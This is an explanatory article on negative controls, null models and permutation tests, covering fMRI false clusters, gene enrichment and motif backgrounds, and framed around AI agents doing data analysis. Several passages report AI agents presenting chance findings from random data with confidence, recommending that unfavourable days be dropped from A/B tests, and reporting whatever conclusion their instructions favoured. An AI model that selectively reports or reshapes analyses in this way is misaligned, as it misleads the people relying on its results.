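# Negative controls and null models as safeguards for AI-run data analysis

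## Negative controls, null models and AI data analysts

A negative control is a run of an analysis where the effect in question is known to be absent. Any effect it finds is a false positive, and the rate of false positives shows how far to trust the same method on data where the answer is unknown. Laboratory scientists have long run negative controls beside their experiments. Statisticians do something similar with null models, which are rules for generating random data without the pattern of interest. Both matter more now that AI agents analyse data, often with little human review. These agents are language models that write and run code over many steps to carry out an analysis and report the result.

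In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a simulated dataset on the behaviour of 100 people. Its 5 demographic and 6 behavioural variables were random noise, so any relation among them was due to chance. He asked the agent whether the data held any interesting patterns. A few minutes later it reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month (correlation −0.23, p = 0.019), and added a graph and a guess about why postgraduates did not quite fit the trend. When Kucharski remarked that it had compared a lot of things, the agent corrected for the roughly 25 tests it had run and withdrew the finding.

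A fresh session on the same data produced different but equally confident claims. The agent reported that women had about twice as many leisure activities as men (12.4 a month against 5.8, p = 0.0001), and that the link between screen time and exercise changed direction with age and with occupation. It gave a reason why each claim mattered, for survey design or for public health messaging. Two sessions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they do show a limit of correcting for multiple comparisons, the obvious remedy. In the first session the agent multiplied its p-value by 25 and got 0.475, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same correction turns the p-value for the sex difference into 0.0025, which passes. It would have removed that finding only if the second session had made about 500 or more comparisons.

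### The statistical terms

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that education and leisure activities are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.019 means that about 19 in 1,000 samples of unrelated variables would show a correlation at least this strong. As Gan (2025) points out in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis was certainly true in the simulated dataset, even though the p-value was 0.019.

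Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, or false positive. When the null hypothesis is true, a sound test with that threshold produces this error 5% of the time. Missing a real effect is a type II error. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Medical researchers conventionally plan for a power of 0.80, which means that if a drug works as well as they assumed, about 80 of 100 trials would detect its effect. Power rises with effect size and sample size.

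The 5% figure holds for a single test that the analyst chose in advance. An agent that runs 25 tests and reports the best one is more likely to report a false positive. If the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 in about 72% of datasets that contain only noise (1 − 0.95²⁵). In about 38% of them, the smallest p-value would be 0.019 or lower (1 − 0.981²⁵), which is at least as strong as the agent's first finding. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, gives the 0.475 as a simple upper limit for that 38%.

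With many tests, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false, is often the more useful number. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 genes, of which 100 truly affect a disease, with a power of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.05. It will report about 80 of those 100 and about 45 of the other 900, so 45 of the 125 reported genes, or 36%, are false findings. If only 10 genes had an effect, the share would be about 86% at the same power and threshold, and if none did, every reported finding would be false.

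A positive control is a run in a setting where the effect is certainly present, to check that the method can find it. An analysis needs positive controls as well as negative ones, because a method that never reports an effect passes every negative control. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for drugs that stop bacteria from growing biofilm, the protective layer around a colony. On each plate, some wells receive no compound, as negative controls, and the film should grow freely there. Others receive an antibiotic that stops it completely, as positive controls. If either control gives the wrong result, the results for the new compounds on that plate may be meaningless.

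Negative controls do fail in practice. Hunter and colleagues also describe a brain stimulation experiment in which one group of healthy volunteers received no intervention and should have shown no short-term change in motor learning, but some showed a significant change in response accuracy. Something other than the stimulation probably caused this change, so the treated groups' gains should also be interpreted with caution.

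Null models need a more careful definition, because data can be random in many ways. Ecologists, for example, record how many individuals of each species live at each of several sites, and ask whether species avoid or attract one another. Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, describe the usual procedure, in which a program generates random tables that keep each species' total from the real data but scatter the individuals over the sites without regard to other species. If the real table is unusual compared with the random ones, something more than differences in abundance has shaped it. Another null model might also keep the total for each site, because some sites are easier to reach.

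Which totals a null model should keep depends on the ecology of the community under study, so no general ranking can settle it. Molina and Stone criticise an influential attempt at such a ranking, which combined 14 null models with 6 statistics and judged the resulting 84 tests on random tables generated by another algorithm. They argue that this approach tends to favour the null model that most resembles that algorithm, whether or not it suits the community. More generally, a null model is informative only once the analyst has said which features of the data it keeps and which it destroys.

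### Three places for a control

An analyst can create a control by changing the data, the list of candidates, or the question. In genetics, the search for motifs provides clear examples of the first two. Motifs are short DNA or RNA patterns that recur in many sequences and often have a regulatory function.

The method in *Functional 5′ UTR motif discovery with LESMoN* tests up to 5.8 million possible motifs in the stretch of messenger RNA that precedes the protein-coding part. To estimate how many hits are false, it scrambles the letters within blocks of ten, which preserves the local composition, and repeats the search. If 200 motifs pass a threshold on the real sequences and 10 pass it on the scrambled ones, the estimated false discovery rate is 10/200, or 5%. This precaution is reasonable. *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences* cites an earlier study in which six motif-finding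 programs gave high-scoring motifs even for random selections of genome regions.

*MotifMap*, a catalogue of regulatory sites, creates its negative control by changing the motifs and leaving the genome as it is. A motif here is a table of how strongly each position favours each DNA letter. Shuffling the table's columns produces a false motif made of the same parts, called a decoy. The number of sites that match decoys indicates how many matches to the real motif are due to chance. The method discards shuffled motifs that are still too similar to the original, since these could match real sites and inflate the estimate. Laboratories that identify proteins by mass spectrometry also use decoys routinely, in a method called target-decoy search.

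An analyst can also keep the data and the method but change the question, asking about an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect. In studies of air pollution and mortality, one such outcome is the number of deaths on the day before the pollution. Later pollution cannot cause earlier deaths, so an association between the two must come from something else, such as the season. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that epidemiologists commonly require of such a control. The exposure must have no causal effect on the outcome, and the outcome must share the sources of bias that threaten the real question. An outcome that meets only the first condition would show no association even if the study were badly biased.

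These controls catch different errors. Shuffling breaks all links between variables, including those due to confounding, where a third factor drives both the supposed cause and the outcome. It can therefore expose an analysis flexible enough to find patterns in noise, but it cannot detect confounding. Epidemiologists prefer to test an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect, because this leaves the confounding in place to be detected. Decoys are most useful when there are thousands of candidates and the analyst wants to estimate how many of the hits are real.

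A fair control for an agent also repeats the whole pipeline, which is every step from raw data to reported claim, including cleaning, selection, modelling and the choice of what to report. Shuffling the education column in the simulated dataset a thousand times and recomputing only its correlation with leisure activities would give a p-value near 0.019 again, because it omits the step that caused the problem, choosing the strongest of 25 results. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) repeat the whole pipeline in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They shuffle each column of a dataset separately, give the shuffled data to a fresh run of the agent with the original question, and compare its answers over many runs with those on the real data.

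### How an agent analyses data

The user supplies a prompt, and the model replies with a request to run a tool, typically some code. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs the request and adds the output to the text the model works from. The model then makes its next request, perhaps to fix an error or try another test, until it requests to finish or reaches a step limit. In the prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) examines, this loop takes 18 lines of code.

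Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, gave seven models an assignment for third-year statistics students, which was to pick a question, find a dataset, clean and analyse it, and write a paper. Each model had 40 minutes and 60 tool calls for a first version. Another model then graded the work, and the original model revised it twice. Of 147 first versions, 107 ran to completion, including all 21 from Claude Opus 5.5 and all 21 from GPT-6 Sol but only 1 of 21 from the weakest model. The average grade rose from 59% to 76% over the revisions.

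An automatic check in that experiment recorded whether the scripts ran without error, whether a data file existed and whether the paper came out as a PDF. A paper reporting a spurious correlation can meet all three requirements. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that data analysis generally differs from programming in this respect. A coding agent can run its program against tests, and each failure rules out a wrong version. An agent with a fixed dataset has no comparable test of whether a claim about the world is true. Further analysis mostly produces more plausible explanations, and only new experiments, controls and replications reduce their number.

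### Cheap analyses and convincing reports

Long before there were AI agents, researchers tried several analyses and reported the most attractive one, a practice usually called p-hacking when the aim is a significant result. The labour involved partly limited this. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe the loss of that limit at Meta, where an agent helps staff interpret A/B tests, experiments that compare versions of a product on random groups of users. Trying another metric or time window now takes one request and a few seconds. Some users asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days. Fixed, tested code computes the figures in this system, so they can be calculated correctly even when the metric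 or time period was wrongly chosen.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI agents each fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset and chose one to report. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Agents given opposite beliefs in their instructions tended to report different and often opposite conclusions. Yet an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts agreed for 31 of the 40 they examined. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis and none of the other 99, much like readers of a journal article.

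The write-up can also exaggerate a disagreement. Fa and Culjak told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression in a US health survey, and another to find none. Each agent reported what it was told to find. The first reported a drop of 0.0045 points on a depression scale per unit of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported essentially zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the results are compatible, but someone who read only the second report would probably conclude that there was no link.

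Such systems are already in wide use. They include general coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and specialised agents for biomedicine. *Meet Biomni* (Ling, 2026) describes an agent from a Stanford-led team that turns a plain-language request into a whole research workflow. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScientist, which forms hypotheses and tests them on data. Brain Researcher, a harness for brain-imaging analysis, comes with rules about which analyses are allowed and which checks are required. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Poldrack, 2026) lists selective analysis and premature declarations of success among the failures that agents may reproduce.

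The largest of these efforts shows how hard it is to judge such work by reading it. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research on data from millions of mouse brain cells. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*, 1,946 agents did the analysis in 32 minutes, and experts preferred their reports to a single agent's in 45 of 60 blind comparisons. The article notes that these preferences do not establish that the biological explanations were accurate.

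Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce an analysis for almost nothing can also produce serious attempts to refute it for almost nothing, and that researchers have less excuse for leaving those attempts out. At the price Miao and colleagues report, rerunning a whole analysis twenty times on shuffled data would cost about $34.

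## Permutation tests and shuffled-data baselines

A permutation test compares an observed statistic with its values on many random rearrangements of the data. The number of rearrangements limits how small the p-value can be. Twenty rearrangements are just enough to test a single claim at the usual threshold of 0.05, and running them with Miao and colleagues' agents would cost about $34.

### The test step by step

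Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to five of ten mice, chosen at random, to test whether it lowers blood pressure. The analyst first chooses a statistic, such as the average pressure of the untreated mice minus that of the treated ones. The analyst then shuffles the labels "treated" and "untreated" among the mice, leaving the pressures unchanged, and recomputes the difference. After many shuffles, the analyst counts how many gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The test requires exchangeability, which means that if the drug has no effect, the shuffled data are as probable as the observed data. This condition holds here because the laboratory assigned the groups at random and a drug with no effect leaves each mouse's pressure the same in either group.

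There are 252 ways to choose five mice out of ten, so a computer can go through them all. If the treated mice have the five lowest pressures, no other arrangement gives as large a difference, and the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. Ten mice cannot give a smaller one. With 20 mice in each group there are about 138 billion arrangements, and analysts use a random sample of them instead. If b of m random shuffles match or exceed the observed statistic, the p-value is

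p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

Many genomics programs have reported a p-value of b/m, where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number whose results match or exceed the real one. This value can be zero, and Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why that is wrong in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If there is no effect, the real result is one more draw from the same distribution as the m shuffled results. It is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so the chance that b or fewer shuffles match or exceed it is (b + 1)/(m + 1). A p-value of zero would mean that the observed result could not occur without an effect, but the observed arrangement is itself one of the possible arrangements.

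The difference matters most when there are few shuffles. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, an analyst who uses b/m rejects the null hypothesis when b is 0 or 1. When there is no effect, this happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate. With the correct formula, the analyst rejects it only when b is 0, which gives p = 1/21, or 0.048.

The formula is exact if no shuffle repeats another or the original, according to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014). Most programs allow repeats, which makes the formula slightly too cautious when few arrangements are possible. Phipson and Smyth give an example with two groups of five and 100 random shuffles that all fall short of the observed result. The formula gives a p-value of 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080.

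### Testing many candidates at once

Small errors in p-values can add up over thousands of tests. Phipson and Smyth consider a laboratory that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and reports the p-value as b/m, the fraction of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero.

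The correct formula avoids this error, but a strict threshold then requires many shuffles. Suppose an analyst tests 800 DNA motifs at 0.05 with the Bonferroni correction. Each motif then needs a p-value of 0.05/800, or 0.0000625. The smallest p-value the formula can give with m shuffles is 1/(m + 1), so the analyst needs at least 15,999 shuffles, and even then a motif passes only if no shuffle reaches its score. Each shuffle serves all 800 motifs, which makes about 12.8 million scores. A computer can calculate that many simple scores quickly. If an agent had to redo its whole analysis on each shuffle, at the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid, the shuffles would cost about $27,000.

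The maximum statistic needs far fewer shuffles. For each shuffle, the analyst scores all 800 motifs and records only the highest score. A motif in the real data is significant if its score exceeds at least 95% of these maxima. If no motif has an effect, the highest real score comes from the same distribution as the shuffled maxima, so it passes in only about 5% of datasets, and no other motif can pass unless it does. Nineteen shuffles are enough in principle for a test at the 5% level. With 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, already corrected for all 800 tests.

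This method also accounts for overlap between candidates. If many of the 800 motifs are near-copies of one another, there are fewer independent opportunities for a high score to arise by chance. This lowers the shuffled maxima and therefore the threshold, whereas the Bonferroni threshold stays the same. The scores need a common scale, because otherwise the most variable candidate supplies nearly every maximum and real effects among the others go unnoticed.

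Brain-imaging researchers often use this approach. *Humans can use positive and negative spectrotemporal correlations*, a study of how people hear pitch rise and fall, compared the largest cluster of responding brain tissue with the largest cluster in each of 10,000 permutations. For individual participants, the researchers used 100 permutations, so those p-values could not be below 1/101, about 0.01.

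### Repeating the selection on every shuffle

The maximum statistic works because the analyst repeats the search for the best candidate on every shuffle. Any other step that uses the labels also needs to be repeated on every shuffle, or pure noise can look like an excellent result.

The standard demonstration is in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. It concerns cross-validation, in which an analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits a model to nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The simulated data have 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors that are random noise, so no model can have a true error rate below 50%. The analyst first uses all 50 samples to find the 100 predictors most correlated with class, then cross-validates a simple classifier on those 100.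 The average cross-validated error is about 3%.

The error is so low because the analyst used the test samples to choose the predictors. With 50 samples, the best 100 of 5,000 noise predictors each have a correlation with class of roughly 0.33 or more by chance, and together they separate the two classes almost perfectly, including the samples later used for testing. If the analyst chooses the 100 predictors again each time, using only the samples not held back for testing, the error returns to about 50%.

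This mistake is common enough that Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* teach it as "the wrong way to do cross validation", and slides from the University of Michigan use the example with 5,000 predictors. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, on detecting ovarian cancer from blood proteins, cites an experiment in which selection outside the cross-validation produced perfect classification of fake data. *A Case Study* shows why the mistake is tempting. It describes a researcher with 75 samples from each of two classes and about 10,000 predictors who hoped for at least 80% accuracy, but a broad search over two kinds of model reached just under 60%.

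A shuffled-data baseline can expose the mistake, but only if the shuffling comes before the selection. Suppose the analyst in the textbook example shuffles the class labels, then selects 100 predictors and cross-validates as before. The shuffled runs also give errors of about 3%, so the original result is unremarkable. Now suppose the analyst keeps the original 100 predictors and shuffles only the labels. The classifier gets about half the samples wrong, because the predictors were chosen to fit the original labels. With 999 shuffles of this kind, the original 3% would have a p-value of 0.001, even though every predictor is noise.

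A step that never uses the labels, such as removing genes that are inactive in every sample, gives the same result on every shuffle, so it doesn't need to be repeated. It is harder to tell which of an agent's decisions used the labels. If an agent saw the main result before it decided which outliers to remove, that decision depended on the labels, and rerunning only its final script on shuffled data would not account for this. It is safer to run the agent from scratch on each shuffled dataset, as Rewolinski and colleagues do.

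### When observations are not exchangeable

Free shuffling is a mistake when observations are related to one another. Suppose the laboratory measures each of its ten mice ten times. Shuffling the 100 readings individually would scatter each mouse's readings over both groups, and the lasting differences between mice would largely average out. The differences between the shuffled groups would then be too small, and an ordinary result would look exceptional. Because the laboratory assigned the drug to whole mice, the analyst must shuffle by mouse. There are still only 252 ways to split the mice into two groups of five, however many readings there are.

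If a laboratory processes most of its treated samples in one batch on Monday and most of the others in a second batch on Tuesday, any difference between the days will look like a treatment effect. Permutation within blocks addresses this by shuffling labels only among samples from the same day, so that the shuffled data contain the same difference between days as the real data. In the pitch study, the researchers similarly shuffled the sound labels within each scanner run.

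Shuffling only within blocks reduces the number of possible arrangements. Five pairs of samples with swaps only within pairs have 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value for a one-sided test is 0.031. If the laboratory processed all the treated samples on Monday and all the untreated samples on Tuesday, shuffling within each day leaves the labels unchanged, and the analyst cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the day. Family data need similar restrictions because relatives resemble each other. An analyst can swap labels between siblings or exchange whole families of the same size, but should not shuffle individuals across families.

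Rotation tests can help when there are too few possible permutations. The analyst treats each gene's values across the samples as the coordinates of a point and applies the same random rotation to every gene. This preserves the correlations between genes and allows an unlimited number of rotations, but the test requires normally distributed errors.

Time series and maps are harder still to shuffle correctly, because each value resembles its neighbours, a property called autocorrelation. Two smooth series often rise and fall together by chance. Shuffling the points of one series destroys its smoothness, so the shuffled correlations are too small and a chance correlation in the real data looks significant. Analysts use surrogates instead, which are artificial series or maps that keep the autocorrelation but have no link to the other variable. A simple way to make one from a stable time series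 is to shift it by a random interval and move the part that runs off the end to the beginning. For a map of the brain's surface, a spin test projects it onto a sphere and rotates it by a random angle.

### False clusters in brain imaging

Two brain studies have measured how much damage a poor null model can do. The first concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers often test clusters of voxels instead of single ones to gain statistical power. They keep the voxels that pass an initial cut-off, the cluster-defining threshold, and then check whether any connected group of them is larger than chance would produce. The main software packages relied on assumptions about the noise to calculate the cluster size expected by chance.

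In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested those assumptions on scans of healthy people at rest. They made up schedules for tasks that nobody had performed, drew random groups of people and ran the standard analyses. Any significant cluster was a false positive, which a sound method would produce in 5% of analyses. The preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), used scans of 396 people from Beijing and Cambridge and reported 1,000 random analyses for each of 128 combinations of settings. The published version added scans from Oulu and reported 3 million analyses.

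With the lenient cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, one comparison of two groups, with 20 people in all, had a false positive rate of 13–20% for the package SPM, 14–18% for the standard method in FSL and 23–31% for AFNI. The stricter threshold of 0.001 gave much lower rates, though they were still usually above 5%. Many researchers used an informal rule that combined the 0.001 threshold with a minimum of 10 voxels. With all but one of the tools, this rule produced at least one false cluster in 50–90% of analyses. Tests of single voxels were valid but often too cautious.

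Eklund and his co-authors traced the excess mainly to autocorrelation. The similarity between voxels fades more slowly with distance than the packages assumed, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the packages calculated. The packages also assumed that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, but it is smoother in some parts than in others. A permutation test needs neither assumption, and its false positive rate was close to 5% in comparisons of two groups. Fixing a bug in AFNI that several news reports blamed for the excess lowered the rate in one example only from 31.0% to 27.1%.

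The most quoted figure, a false positive rate of 70%, came from a single combination of settings, with 40 people from Oulu in one group. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*, accept that using the highest observed rate gave too pessimistic a view. The original article also implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols withdrew that number on the NISOx blog, in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He estimated that about 3,500 papers had used a threshold of 0.01 or weaker, and that about 13,000 others had not corrected for multiple tests, which is generally worse.

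Scott Slotnick argued that resting scans are not valid null data for task studies. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* that they had also randomly split similar people who performed a real task into two groups and found the same false positive rates.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the theory behind SPM. Its formulas are approximations that hold only for high thresholds, so failure at 0.01 was to be expected. They repeated one two-group comparison at 0.001, with voxels close to their original size of about 3 mm, and found acceptable error rates. The voxel size may matter, because *Cluster failure* had used the default of 2 mm. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on the article, note that the results of these methods depend heavily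 on voxel size. The two sides agree that the 0.01 threshold is unsafe with these methods, but disagree about how well 0.001 works.

Flandin and Friston also pointed out that the permutation test had failed in some analyses of a single group. A single group has no group labels to shuffle, so the test randomly flips the sign of each person's result. This is valid only if, without an effect, errors above and below zero are equally likely. Eklund's team had given everyone the same imaginary schedule, so any regular fluctuation in the scans that matched it would have appeared as a shared effect.

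Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tested this explanation in *Cluster failure revisited* by giving each person a different random schedule. The error rates did not fall. But the scans did contain artefacts, especially around a large vein at the top of the brain, where the signal in many people correlated with the imaginary tasks. Comparing two groups cancels out such artefacts, but they remain when testing one group. Removing the artefacts with a trained classifier and using a two-sided test brought the permutation test's error rate to about 5% for Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, the researchers also had to retrain the classifier on scans from that site. An automatic check of image quality had found no major difference between the three sites.

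A better test may support only some of a paper's findings. *Different spatial patterns of brain atrophy and global functional connectivity impairments*, a study of major depression, used the 0.01 threshold, and its original results disappeared at 0.001. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles still found reduced connectivity in some regions at p < 0.05, but the loss of grey matter narrowly missed significance.

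### Random brain maps and gene categories

The second study shows what happens when analysts shuffle the wrong thing. Phipson and Smyth advise shuffling samples rather than genes when either is possible, because genes are not independent. Researchers who compare brain maps with gene atlases have usually shuffled genes. They correlate a map of some property, such as the density of a cell type, with the activity of each gene across brain regions. They then average the correlations within categories of genes, such as those involved in learning, and compare each average with the averages for random sets of genes.

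Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, ran enrichment analysis on 10,000 maps that gave each brain region a random number. They used real gene data from mice and humans, with the false discovery rate set at 0.05, then repeated the analysis after randomising each gene's data separately. With randomised genes, the average category was significant for about 0.002% of the maps. With real genes, it was significant for 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, which they report as 875-fold and 582-fold increases. The worst categories were significant for 23% of the maps in mice and 25% in humans.

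These false positives arise because genes in the same category often have similar patterns of activity. When a random map happens to correlate with one of them, it tends to correlate with the others too. If 50 genes have a typical correlation of 0.3 with each other, their average correlation with a random map varies about four times as widely from map to map as it would for 50 unrelated genes. Random sets of genes lack most of this similarity, so comparing a category with them makes an ordinary chance result look extreme.

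Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby regions to have similar values, makes the problem worse. When Fulcher and colleagues used random maps with this property, which real brain maps also have, the average false-positive rate rose to 2.8% in mice and 2.2% in humans. The worst mouse category was significant for 37% of the maps, and the worst human category for 36%.

The errors are hard to notice because they look like sensible biology. Genes involved in brain function tend to have similar activity patterns, so their categories have some of the highest false positive rates. In mice, "learning" was significant for 20% of the purely random maps and "regulation of synaptic plasticity" for 23%. Fulcher and colleagues surveyed 76 published analyses and found that researchers more often reported categories with high false positive rates. This suggests that the bias has affected the literature,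 but it doesn't show which findings are false, because some of these categories may really be linked to the brain maps.

Fulcher and colleagues propose fixing this by randomising the map instead of the genes. They tested the approach on 14 real analyses of cell densities and brain connections. With random genes as the null model, 9 of the 14 had at least one significant category. With random maps only one did, and with autocorrelated random maps none did. For example, the link between "aerobic respiration" and the density of oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, had p-values of 0.0000005, 0.01 and 0.06 under the three null models. The lack of significant results under the third model does not prove that the findings in all nine analyses were false. The mouse analyses covered only 38 regions of the cortex, which may be too few to detect a modest effect.

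Random maps are sometimes the less strict choice. For the density of inhibitory cells in mice, they produced 149 significant categories, while random genes produced 8. The density map follows a broad gradient that many genes share, so almost any set of genes correlates with it better than with a random map. The right null model depends on whether the analyst wants to know if a category stands out from other genes or if it is related to the map at all. Fulcher and colleagues also suggest randomising maps separately within major divisions of the brain, which is a form of permutation within blocks.

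Their smallest p-values also depend on the assumption that results from random maps follow a normal curve. They generated 40,000 random maps for each category, so (b + 1)/(m + 1) cannot fall below about 0.000025. They fitted a normal curve to the results to obtain smaller values, and they recommend a full permutation test for any specific analysis. *Grey matter atrophy signatures and their genetic associations*, a later study of Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis by other researchers, used their software with 1,000 permutations that preserved autocorrelation. This limits p-values to about 0.001 or higher, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 50 categories.

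## Motif enrichment in DNA and the choice of background sequences

Biologists use motif enrichment to look for the proteins that control a group of genes. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA at short preferred sequences, called motifs, and turn nearby genes up or down. A motif that is unusually common near the group's genes therefore suggests which factor controls them. To test this, the analyst compares the sequences of interest, the foreground, with a background set that should resemble them in everything but the motif. The background set serves as the null model, and a poor one can produce a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ from pure noise.

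### Scoring and counting motifs

A factor's binding sites differ slightly, so analysts describe its motif with a position weight matrix, a table of how likely each DNA letter is at each position. To make one, they line up known sites and count the letters at each position, usually adding a small pseudocount so that no probability is zero. If 8 of 10 known sites have a G in the first position and none has a T, then with a pseudocount of 1 per letter, the probability of G is 9/14, or 0.64, and that of T is 1/14, or 0.07.

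A program then scores every stretch of DNA that is as long as the motif:

score = Σ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the letter at position i according to the matrix, and qᵢ is that letter's frequency in ordinary DNA. If all four letters are equally common, a G in the first position adds 1.36 to the score and a T subtracts 1.81. A stretch counts as a match if its total passes a threshold. The choice of threshold strongly affects the number of matches. In *Rigorous and thorough bioinformatic analyses of olfactory receptor promoters*, Young, Luche and Trask (2011) got about ten times as many when they relaxed it slightly.

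In the simplest test of enrichment, the analyst counts how many sequences in each set contain at least one match. Suppose that K of all N sequences contain the motif and that n of the N are in the foreground. If the motif has nothing to do with the grouping, the probability that exactly k foreground sequences contain it follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

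C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The one-sided Fisher's exact test adds up these probabilities for the observed k and all larger values. A permutation test over every possible relabelling of the sequences as foreground or background would give the same p-value. Fisher's test therefore also requires exchangeability, which here means that without a real effect, a sequence is equally likely to contain the motif whichever set it comes from.

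### A significant motif in random letters

That condition is easy to break. For example, 1,000 foreground sequences of 200 random letters might have a GC content (the share of letters that are G or C) of 60%, while 1,000 background sequences have a GC content of 40%. G and C then each have a probability of 0.3 in the foreground and 0.2 in the background, so a fixed six-letter word made only of G and C is (0.3/0.2)⁶, or about 11, times as frequent in the foreground.

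A six-letter word can start at 195 places in each sequence and can lie on either strand, so it has 390 chances to occur. The probability that a sequence contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.3⁶)³⁹⁰ in the foreground and 1 − (1 − 0.2⁶)³⁹⁰ in the background. About 247 foreground sequences and 25 background sequences will contain the word. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁵³, even though every letter was generated at random.

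The usual precautions do not help. A Bonferroni correction for all 4,096 six-letter words leaves the p-value near 10⁻⁴⁹. Repeating the test on fresh sequences from the same two sources would reproduce the finding, because the sources really do differ in GC content. If the word were GGGCGG, the core of the binding site of the well-known factor Sp1, the analyst would also have a ready biological explanation.

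Differences of this kind are common in real data. According to Worsley Hunt, Mathelier and colleagues (2014), in *Improving analysis of transcription factor binding sites within ChIP-Seq data*, promoters, the regions just before genes where transcription starts, tend to have a higher GC content than the rest of the genome. Other DNA that is open to proteins does too. Comparing such regions with random pieces of the genome is therefore similar to the example above.

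### What each background preserves

There are several ways to make a fairer background, and each keeps some features of the foreground and loses others.

| Background | What it keeps | What it loses or leaves unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Random genomic sequences | Repeats and other natural patterns of the whole genome | The foreground's GC content |
| Single-base shuffle | Each sequence's length and letter counts | Letter pairs, repeats, local changes in composition |
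| Dinucleotide shuffle | Also the count of every adjacent pair of letters | Longer patterns, repeats, local changes in composition |
| Sliding-window shuffle | Roughly the local composition along each sequence | Longer patterns and repeats |
| GC-matched genomic sequences | GC content, with the natural patterns of real DNA | Pair frequencies, type of region |
| Matched peaks or input samples | Biases of the experiment and the type of region | Any true motif that both sets share |

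A single-base shuffle randomly reorders the letters of each foreground sequence. This would solve the problem in the example, since both sets would have a GC content of 60%. It fails on real mammalian DNA, which has few CpG pairs (a C followed directly by a G). Cells attach a methyl group to most of these Cs, and a methylated C easily mutates to T. Over evolution, most CpG pairs have become TG, or CA where the mutation happened on the other strand. The human genome has about a quarter as many CpG pairs as expected from its letter frequencies. Shuffling restores the missing pairs, so compared with the shuffled sequences, almost any stretch of human DNA seems short of motifs containing CG and rich in motifs containing TG or CA.

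The dinucleotide shuffle avoids this by keeping the number of every adjacent pair. The standard method, which Stephen Altschul and Bruce Erickson published in 1985, treats the sequence as a walk from letter to letter. For the sequence ACGACTAGT, it works as follows:

1. List the letters that follow each letter. A leads to C, C and G; C leads to G and T; G leads to A and T; and T leads to A.
2. For every letter except the one that ends the sequence (T), pick one entry at random to use last. These last exits must lead from every letter to T. The choice A→C, C→G, G→A goes round in a circle, so the program has to pick again. The choice A→C, C→T, G→A works.
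3. Shuffle the other entries in each list and put the last exit at the end. A's list might become G, C, C.
4. Start from the original first letter and keep moving to the next unused entry in the current letter's list.

The result is AGTACGACT, which has the same eight pairs as the original. Without the second step, the walk could reach a T with no exits left before it had used every pair.

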